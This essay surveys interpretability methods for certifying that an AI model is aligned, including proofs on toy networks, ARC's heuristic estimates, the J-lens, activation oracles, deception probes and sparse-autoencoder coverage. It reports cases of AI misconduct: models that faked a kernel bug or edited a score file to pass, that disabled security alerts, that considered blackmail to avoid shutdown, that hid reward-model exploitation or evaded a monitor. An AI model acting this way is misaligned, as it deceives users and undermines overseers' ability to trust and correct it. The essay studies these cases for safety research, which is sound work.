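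There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs, but part of the explanation allows a proof to check far fewer. Because of how these networks add up their internal contributions, a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. The resulting proof is called cubic because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Shorter proofs also use the attention pattern and approximations that save more work.

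| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one technique for tightening bounds | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of ignorance, the number of quantities a proof must take from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them. The shorter proofs generally used more understanding. But they gave looser guarantees, because the explanation isn't quite true. The networks' attention mostly follows a simple pattern, and the proofs have to treat every departure from it as potentially harmful. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely. This is the main evidence that the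 method measures faithfulness and not just mathematical ingenuity, though Gross and colleagues call it suggestive.

Gross and colleagues also found a problem that gets worse as networks get larger. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 10 in either direction. But without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof can only guarantee that the total is no more than 100. When errors multiply as they pass through a network, the gap between the typical case and the worst case grows much faster. In one attempt, replacing three of the network's matrices with simple approximations gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors in a network cancel.

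Progress towards larger models since then has been slow. Later work on networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. But researchers still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for many layers at once. Going from one layer to the next, the bound on the error follows the rule

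error bound at this layer = K × (error bound at the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2, ten layers multiply an early error by 1,024.

The experiments mainly used a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of a certain type, but not for the whole model. Some of the new error comes from interactions between features, because a list of features explains a model best when each feature acts alone. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions helped. When researchers kept only the strongest feature for each unit on each input in one layer, this crosscoder preserved 63% of what the full list of features could reproduce, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Its features are easier to reason about, but the method is still far from giving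 a guarantee about a story-writing model, and even further from giving one about a frontier model.

A longer-standing limit is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove, such as "outputs the largest of four numbers", and "behaves as its developers intend" is too imprecise. The guarantees also concern average performance, so even a proof of 99.9% accuracy on the toy task would allow almost 17,000 wrong answers without identifying any of them.

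### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues suggested that it might help to give up worst-case guarantees and aim for good estimates. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been trying to do this. Its heuristic explanations assume that things are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Under that assumption, the estimated total of the 100 errors in the example above would be about zero. Unlike a valid proof, this estimate would need revising if someone later showed that the errors all pointed the same way.

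ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the same toy networks, roughly following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

An estimate can be close by luck, so ARC needed another way to grade explanations. Its answer was surprise accounting, in which the best explanation is the one with the smallest

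total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so guessing one coin toss correctly has a surprise of 1 bit and guessing ten in a row has a surprise of 10. The first term penalises explanations that are long or arbitrary, and the second penalises explanations that leave the behaviour looking like a coincidence.

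In an invented example, a circuit takes eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. It passes the inputs through a complicated network of logic gates to get a value g, sends g down two wires, and joins the wires at a final gate. Assume each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and each wire had a 50% chance of having a NOT on it.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behaviour | Total |
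|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 bit | about 106 bits | about 107 bits |
| The final gate is OR, and exactly one of its wires has a NOT | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

With no explanation, each output looks like a coin toss, and all 256 tosses have come up TRUE. An OR gate with unrelated inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so knowing about the gate makes the behaviour less surprising, but 256 TRUE outputs would still take remarkable luck. The third explanation is that the circuit computes "g or not g", which is TRUE whatever g is. This accounts for every output without luck, and without anyone having to untangle the gates that compute g.

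This is attractive to a certifier because it gives understanding an endpoint. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. If an engineer had found the circuit above by trying about four at random, the selection would account for 2 bits, so an explanation with a total surprise of 2 bits would be a full understanding. If the best available explanation of a trained network has far more surprise than the training accounts for, the network has some structure that nobody has found.

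But the totals depend on what one treats as random. If the final gate could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, noticing that it was an OR would take 4 bits instead of 1. ARC acknowledged that its choice of alternatives was somewhat arbitrary and that it had no general method for choosing them. A certifier who used this measure would have to set the rules for choosing alternatives in advance, or a developer could choose rules that made its explanation look complete.

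### ARC's progress in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes it as beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The usual way to find out how a network behaves on average is to run it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that there is always a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well on average over random networks of a given design, and calls this the matching sampling principle. A mechanistic method works from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

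An ARC researcher explains the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates with a problem about whole numbers. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 540 score +1 and 460 score −1, those scores add up to 80. Sampling gives an estimate of 80/1,000, or 0.08, on the assumption that the rest are like the ones checked. The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores average out to zero and are unrelated to each other. The 1,000 known scores therefore don't change the estimate for the other numbers, and the estimated average is 80/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

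The estimate can be badly wrong if the presumption is false. ARC expects that someone could then correct it by adding a further argument. The reason for accepting this risk is deceptive alignment. The assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour fails for a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

ARC's clearest success came in 2026, when *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic network of stacked layers, "without running the model even once". The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread, from those of the previous layer. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. ARC also has fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several related estimation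 problems.

But these networks have random weights, so they have not learned anything. Training adds structure, which makes the default assumptions fail. ARC has made some progress with trained two-layer networks. However, *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained networks that nobody has fully explained, includes one with just 432 parameters, and ARC would consider matching random sampling on that network a major breakthrough. ARC also thinks that matching sampling is generally easier than full understanding. The researcher who described the number problem writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of using learned structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

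Researchers also haven't agreed on a precise meaning for "mechanistic". A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the matching sampling principle might supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The ARC researcher admits that ARC uses "mechanistic" without a clear definition.

Some of this work supports Hubinger's idea of asking why the developer ended up with that particular model. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, examining the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it appears. A certifier who took this argument seriously would want access to the training run as well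 as the finished model.

### Where prediction, truth and plausibility come apart

Suppose a developer trains a copy of its model on the same data, and the copy predicts the original's behaviour almost perfectly. The developer would pass a prediction test without being able to explain anything the model does. If the original behaves well only because it recognises tests, the copy will probably recognise them too, and its predictions will stay accurate throughout testing.

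An explanation can also be completely true but too long for anyone to check, such as the record of running a toy network on every possible input. At one operation per second, a person would need about 4.5 million years to go through its 2⁴⁷ operations, compared with just over a year for the cubic proof and 24 days for the shortest proof in the table. A frontier model has billions of weights, while the toy network has a few thousand.

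A computer can check explanations that people can't, and Redwood and ARC are both interested in explanations that no human ever reads. Redwood accepts that powerful AI systems may think in ways that can't be described understandably. ARC has conjectured that, at least for certain surprising properties, an explanation that a computer could check efficiently always exists. Dunbar (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, describes the conjecture as an attempt to measure the limits of interpretability, and proposes a class of wide networks with nearly independent outputs as a good place to study it. Even if the conjecture is true, someone would still have to find the explanation. A certifier who accepted it would be trusting the checking program, much as a mathematician might accept a computer-assisted proof. That might justify a certificate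 if outsiders could inspect the program, but it would not mean that anyone understood the model.

Finally, a short, clear and convincing explanation can still fail when someone intervenes on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A well-known explanation of how language models repeat earlier text shows how such confidence can arise. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a model tends to predict "Potter". The standard explanation is that one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a second head, called an induction head, finds the word marked "Harry", which is "Potter", and copies it.

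Redwood Research tested a simple version of this account on a two-layer model, using text where such repetition was likely to help. The account recovered only 35% of the model's performance, so it was partly right but left out most of what made the model perform well. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the induction head match three consecutive words instead of one, letting more information from the current position reach it, and making a special case of three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word.

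Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later described negative results like this as the work's core contribution. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he didn't expect anyone to. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method. Shlegeris now recommends judging work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task. Another researcher replied that the method had been used with decent success on very small models, and that explanations of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well when he tested them.

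## What alignment would look like inside a model

Suppose a developer had an explanation of its model that passed every test proposed so far. It could say which parts of the network produced each answer and still not know whether the model was aligned, because no part of a network comes labelled "aligned". Someone has to decide which internal fact would make the word true. There are four main candidates:

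- The model represents a goal, and an examiner can read it off.
- The model has no intent to harm or deceive.
- The model has a stable character that drives its behaviour in every context.
- There is no single fact, only a great many tendencies that depend on context.

Settling one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. For example, a model that never deceives anyone could still have a goal its developers would hate.

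### Reading off a goal

The best recent evidence that an examiner might be able to identify a model's goal from its internals comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later, even if the model never says them.

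Like a probe, the J-lens scores activations against directions. But a probe's direction comes from labelled examples, and the J-lens calculates its directions from the network itself. There is one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. For each layer, the researchers work out how a small change in the activations would change the network's final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average the result over 1,000 texts:

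J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer).

J is a grid of numbers because each layer has many activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the step that normally turns the final layer into words, gives every token a score. J is averaged over texts because an activation might push the model towards a word in one text for reasons specific to that text.

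The model seems to use the patterns that the lens reads. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, it answered "Rugby". They call these patterns the J-space and compare them to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Without it, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that needed several steps of unwritten reasoning.

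Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the J-space was a significant finding whether or not it resembles a workspace. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he also warned that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis of such results.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on a model organism with a hidden goal. Its makers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They had also trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Even when the researchers asked it "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens. In a comparison model without the hidden goal, neither word appeared there on any prompt.

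This is a striking result, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. "Reward" and "bias" also don't identify the model's goal, because they would fit either exploiting biased rewards or avoiding doing so. The researchers acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model combines them.

A second model organism gives another reason for caution. Its makers first trained it on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then had it practise coding, and it learned to cheat during that practice. When the researchers asked it for a routine program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. But deception-related words were already common after training on the documents alone, and the practice only made the signal stronger. Some of the signal may still have reflected what the model had read about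 rather than what it was about to do.

### Translating activations into sentences

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. An examiner could ask an oracle what the model being examined is trying to achieve. The oracle would answer in sentences, which can state a goal in a way that a list of words can't. The paper reports that the oracles worked in settings unlike their training and did at least as well as the best existing methods on auditing tests.

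The oracle may make up a plausible answer. If it can tell from the activations that the model is reading an email about being shut down, it could write a convincing sentence about self-preservation without detecting that motive. Part of the standard training may encourage such guesses, because it rewards the oracle for predicting the words that came before or after the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with this task and with the set of conversations used in training. It proposes using a better set of conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and several points in the text.

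Another method, the natural-language autoencoder, turns activations into text and then tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. This somewhat favors informative text, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that all these free-text methods can produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. One way to check is to insert a known concept and see whether the method detects it. Viswanath reports that a natural-language autoencoder did so, with no false positives in four kinds of control, including trials with no inserted concept. But an inserted concept is a simpler target than a motive the model developed itself, and Viswanath says the next step is to test natural cases.

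A model might have no definite goal for even a perfect translator to translate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a certifier would need to know what a model's goal of helping its user implies when the user wants help with something harmful, but there may be nothing in the model that settles this.

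A model might also act on a goal that it doesn't represent anywhere. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no feature for them, because it finds each one through a new search of possible moves. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

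### Writing a villain's plan and making one

A certifier might settle for showing that the model has no intent to do harm. But a model also represents harmful intent when it writes about someone who has it, a problem Grosse illustrated with Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Writing a villain's plan requires many of the same ideas as planning real harm, such as who the target is and how to avoid getting caught. Grosse suggests that the difference may lie in which circuits a feature for harmful intent takes part in. The same feature might contribute to a character's dialogue in one case and to the choice of a real action in the other.

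The J-lens may offer another way to tell a model's own plans from those of a character it is playing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. At the start of its turn, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often scored highly. They did not score highly when the model was being its usual self, and they never did in the base model, the version before it is trained to be an assistant. The trained model seems to keep track that it is playing someone else. A certifier might then treat a harmful plan as harmless if "fictional" came with it.

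Another of their experiments shows why that would be a mistake. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 access to a company's email, where it read that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "survival", "threatening" and "murder". Yet it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. An alarm triggered by "leverage" would have stopped the model when it was about to do the right thing.

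The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", this time because the model had recognised that the situation was artificial. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind. The model then stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

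The word "fictional" can mean that a harmful plan belongs to a character, or that the model is behaving well partly because it thinks nothing is at stake. In the second case, the model might behave differently if the situation were real, so the word's appearance isn't enough reason to excuse the model.

### Deception detectors and their false alarms

Deception might be easier to detect than harmful intent in general. Researchers have trained probes to classify responses as honest or deceptive from a model's activations. To measure how often a probe misses deception or raises a false alarm, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most.

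Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring something about. A poker player's bluff qualifies because it depends on what the opponent will think, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. One way to tell the difference is to change what the listener appears to believe. A dog that has learned to whine at the door whenever it wants to play outside may keep whining at an owner who obviously isn't fooled, but a strategic deceiver would try something else.

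Many tests of deception detectors ask the model to play a part, so it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that there hadn't, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such prompts probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. When they told it it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini. Like an actor on stage, a model that says false things in a role it was asked to play may not be lying.

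A probe's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on whether researchers count playing a liar as deception. Suppose they test a probe on 100 responses in which the model plays a liar and 100 that are plainly honest, and it flags 90 of the first group and 1 of the second. If playing a liar counts as deception, the probe catches 90% of deception with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it doesn't, the test contains no deception, and all 91 flags are false alarms, a rate of 45.5%.

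In other cases the model may be following instructions badly or may have changed its mind:

- **A wrong answer that the model admits to.** An early version of one dataset asked how someone had modified a virus. The user said that a correct answer would help them to build a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model bent on deceiving the user would hardly have said so.
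- **A false statement that the model may believe.** When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make it admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

One possible reply to this argument is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever the reason it was made. Such statements are easier to produce, and a detector for them should also be useful against strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to rely on the reasoning that models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, researchers can clearly label its answer as deceptive. But this method labels deception as honest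 whenever the written reasoning doesn't mention it, so it can't show whether a detector has learned to recognise deception itself or only written mentions of it.

A third reply is to plant a belief by fine-tuning the model on documents that assert it, then train the model to lie about that belief. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this at first, but came to think it mostly replaces one problem with another, because researchers then have to check that the model holds the planted belief. Sometimes it doesn't, especially if the belief is implausible. If the model learns to hide the belief well, the usual way of checking no longer works.

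Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but object that nobody could currently show that it had worked. A developer would want that evidence before cancelling a release because of the detector's result. They think the problem can be solved, and they expect better examples to come from models that act as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

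The blackmail experiment comes close to what they ask for. Nobody told the model to play a blackmailer, and its behaviour changed when the researchers interfered with its belief about the situation. But blackmail is not the same as deception, and 13 cases are too few to validate a detector.

### Harm without deception

Even a perfect deception detector would miss some alignment failures. OpenAI described an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had no hostile aim and wasn't hiding anything.

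Gurnee and colleagues describe two cases in which overeagerness to complete a task led to deception. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When the model couldn't find one, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. In the other, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers.

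These readings would have been useful to anyone monitoring the model, but they seem to depend on the model having represented its own action as fakery. If it had represented editing the file as an acceptable way to raise the score, there might have been no such readings. To catch that mistake, an examiner would have to notice the absence of any representation of what the user would have wanted.

Harm can also come from steps that are individually innocent. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided who got a loan. Its training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the wrong nationality in more critical language. Any one summary might look reasonable, and the discrimination would show up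 only in a comparison of many. Smith and colleagues' first guess is that the model learned this as a reflex, without planning to fool the monitor. If so, there was no harmful intent to find in any single session.

Sabotage spread over many interactions raises the same problem. An examiner might catch the overall plan at any step if the model thinks of it each time, but has to add up the effects of the steps if each comes from a local habit. Habits are also hard to detect with the J-lens, because well-practised computations can bypass the J-space. Anthropic says in a summary for general readers that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

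### A stable character

If harm doesn't require harmful intent, it might be better to ask what sort of character the model has. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. This makes more sense if the training strengthened a character who would behave badly in many situations than if the model learned only the task.

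*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports finding such a character with a sparse autoencoder. One feature steered the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other. The training documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) meant to change how the model represents the assistant. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature and argues that it represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

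*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

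This is some of the best evidence that an internal signature of misalignment can have broad effects, because changing one direction altered behaviour on many subjects. A certifier would find it much easier to check a short list of bad characters than every harmful plan a model could make. But a feature that comes from stories about villains will presumably activate when the model writes such a story, so the Voldemort problem remains. The steering experiments show that these features can cause misalignment, but not whether all misalignment depends on them.

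Training also seems to give a model a more desirable character. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the trained model was still reading the sentence, but only words such as "pain" and "now" in the base model.

But a character can be present without controlling what the model does. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin its answer with the option it had not preferred. The lens showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been forced to choose.

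### Tendencies that depend on context

The model organism that learned to cheat at coding is the clearest evidence that there may be no single fact about whether a model is aligned. After safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat but kept misbehaving as a coding agent. The lens showed deception-related words on coding prompts and no signal on other prompts. An examiner who looked only at conversations would have found nothing wrong in the model's behaviour or internals.

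Smith and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out what it believes from what it does. They know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, and its beliefs change easily with the prompt. Many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

They also take a practical view of belief, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it will do. If the same is true of goals, then "this model is aligned" summarizes how the model would behave in a very large number of situations. Reading its activations could not establish that directly, and would help only by supporting predictions about untested situations.

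So far this view fits the evidence best. Persona features are real regularities, and some are broad, but the same model can behave very differently in a chat and in a coding task. A certificate based on a model's internals would therefore have to list the contexts in which those internals were checked.

### From no bad intent to good intent

Grosse wrote in 2024 that he knew of no promising general strategy for demonstrating that a model is not malign. Even such a demonstration would not show that the model is aligned, because a model with no hostile aims could still act against its developers' intentions, for example by disabling security alerts. To show that a model tends to act as its developers intend, a certifier would need some evidence that it takes their intentions into account and that this affects what it does.

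Gurnee and colleagues have the best evidence of this kind. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. The training did not show it how to behave when nobody interrupted. They then placed it in 27 situations in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and asked for a progress report without asking for a reflection. On a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

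The training had also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference, so the trained model's greater honesty depended on something inside it related to ethics. In a second test, the model had secret instructions to mislead users. The training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions for the relevant words raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement must have come from something the word list didn't capture.

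A model might also represent "honest" because its goal is to look honest to whoever grades it. To distinguish this from a concern for honesty, researchers would have to test the model, in coding tasks as well as in conversation, when honesty would put it at a disadvantage and it confidently predicted that nobody would check. They would have to find each time that the concern for honesty was present and that the model acted on it.

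## How to know that nothing dangerous was missed

Researchers could establish that a model has a concern for honesty by finding one good example of it inside the model and showing that it affects what the model does. A certifier also has to claim that the model has no mechanism that would make it act against its developers' intentions in another situation. That claim covers every computation the model might perform, so a single counterexample would refute it.

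Developers have already wrongly concluded that a model lacked dangerous knowledge. Some train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that the models can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside several such models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

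A search that finds no dangerous mechanism is evidence that none exists only to the extent that the search would have found one. A certifier therefore needs to know the examination's coverage, which is the share of the model's safety-relevant computation it has accounted for. Nobody can measure coverage directly, because that would require knowing what all of the safety-relevant computation is.

### The hope of listing everything

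Enumerative safety is the hope of showing that a model represents nothing dangerous by listing everything it represents. The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic asked how anyone could become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought a complete list of features would help, because researchers could then make claims about all the model's features. Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

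The 2022 paper acknowledged that a list of features wouldn't be enough. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so deception will appear in its list of features. A certifier would want a claim more like "no deception feature takes part in the circuits that choose the model's actions", and supporting that claim requires a list of circuits as well.

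Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a high-confidence safety case needs methods that don't assume in advance which concepts exist. Probes can catch familiar problems, but a model might plan something harmful using concepts that nobody thought to build a probe for, or that people have no word for. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to specify the concepts beforehand.

Some people in the field give less weight to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. One interpretability researcher guessed that this made up only about 35% of the field's expected value. Methods that look for known problems may well be worth having, but a developer that relies on them can claim only that it didn't find the problems it looked for.

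### Three measures, and how each can mislead

The simplest measure of how much of a model a dictionary of features captures is reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the ones the dictionary rebuilds. This measure can mislead because it reflects only the size of what is missing, regardless of how the model uses it. If an activation pattern is pictured as an arrow of length 10, and the rebuilt arrow lacks a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest, the error is 1²/10², or 1% of the squared length. It is 1% whether the missing component is noise or something later layers use to determine whether the model is in a test.

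Researchers therefore also substitute the rebuilt activations for the real ones and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The usual score, loss recovered, has the same formula as the score for causal scrubbing, with rebuilt activations in place of swapped ones. But the baseline is often the loss with the activations set to zero, which makes the predictions far worse. If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.2 and the baseline is 10, the dictionary recovers (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0), or 97.5%. With a lower baseline of 4, the same dictionary recovers (4 − 2.2) / (4 − 2.0), or 90%.

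The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq thought such scores made dictionaries look much better than they were. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he proposed asking how much computing power it would take to train a model that performed as badly as the one with the dictionary inserted. He estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. Studying circuits means inserting dictionaries at several layers, which could lower performance further.

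The two scores differ so much because loss falls very slowly as developers add computing power, and each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq pointed out that a dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

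Leo Gao, another researcher, agreed that the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda also broadly agreed with Bushnaq, but thought the conversion to computing power was difficult because researchers rarely know the right curve for a given model. Nanda thought the field didn't know how to evaluate the quality of a dictionary.

A third measure is the share of features that a person or an AI labeller can describe clearly. A developer might report a share of 95%, but that figure leaves out any feature the dictionary never learned. A feature can also be easy to describe because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Even dictionaries trained on networks with random weights contain readable features, and the usual summary scores often don't show whether a dictionary has captured more complex, learned computation.

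All three measures are normally averages over ordinary text, so a mechanism that is active on one input in 100,000 hardly affects them. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a comparison to the matter that astronomers infer from its gravity without observing it.

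*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula can predict about half of what a dictionary fails to rebuild from the original activations, and that larger and smaller dictionaries mostly do badly on the same passages. So at least some of this remainder has structure, and making the dictionary bigger may not be enough to capture it.

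Some of what is missing is ordinary knowledge. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training tends to produce features for concepts that come up often. A rare concept may never get one, even if the model can use it. A certifier who relies on the dictionary could therefore miss a model's most dangerous plans, which probably come up rarely too.

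Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to make a rough estimate of a population's size. If they catch 100 fish, mark and release them, then catch another 100 and find that 30 have marks, they estimate that the lake contains 100 × 100 / 30, or about 330 fish. The same calculation for the dictionaries gives around 440,000 features, more than three times as many as either run found. The true number would be higher if some features are harder to find than others, as the missing boroughs suggest. But the method assumes that there is a fixed number of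 features to estimate, and there may not be, because two dictionaries can divide up the same computation differently. In that case, a certifier couldn't say what a complete list would contain.

### How much data a dictionary would need

In step V1.2 of Anthropic's 2024 sketch, the developer checks that its dictionary was trained on enough data to learn the features behind a planted backdoor. A short calculation gives the share of the pretraining data (the general text used in the first stage of training) needed for this.

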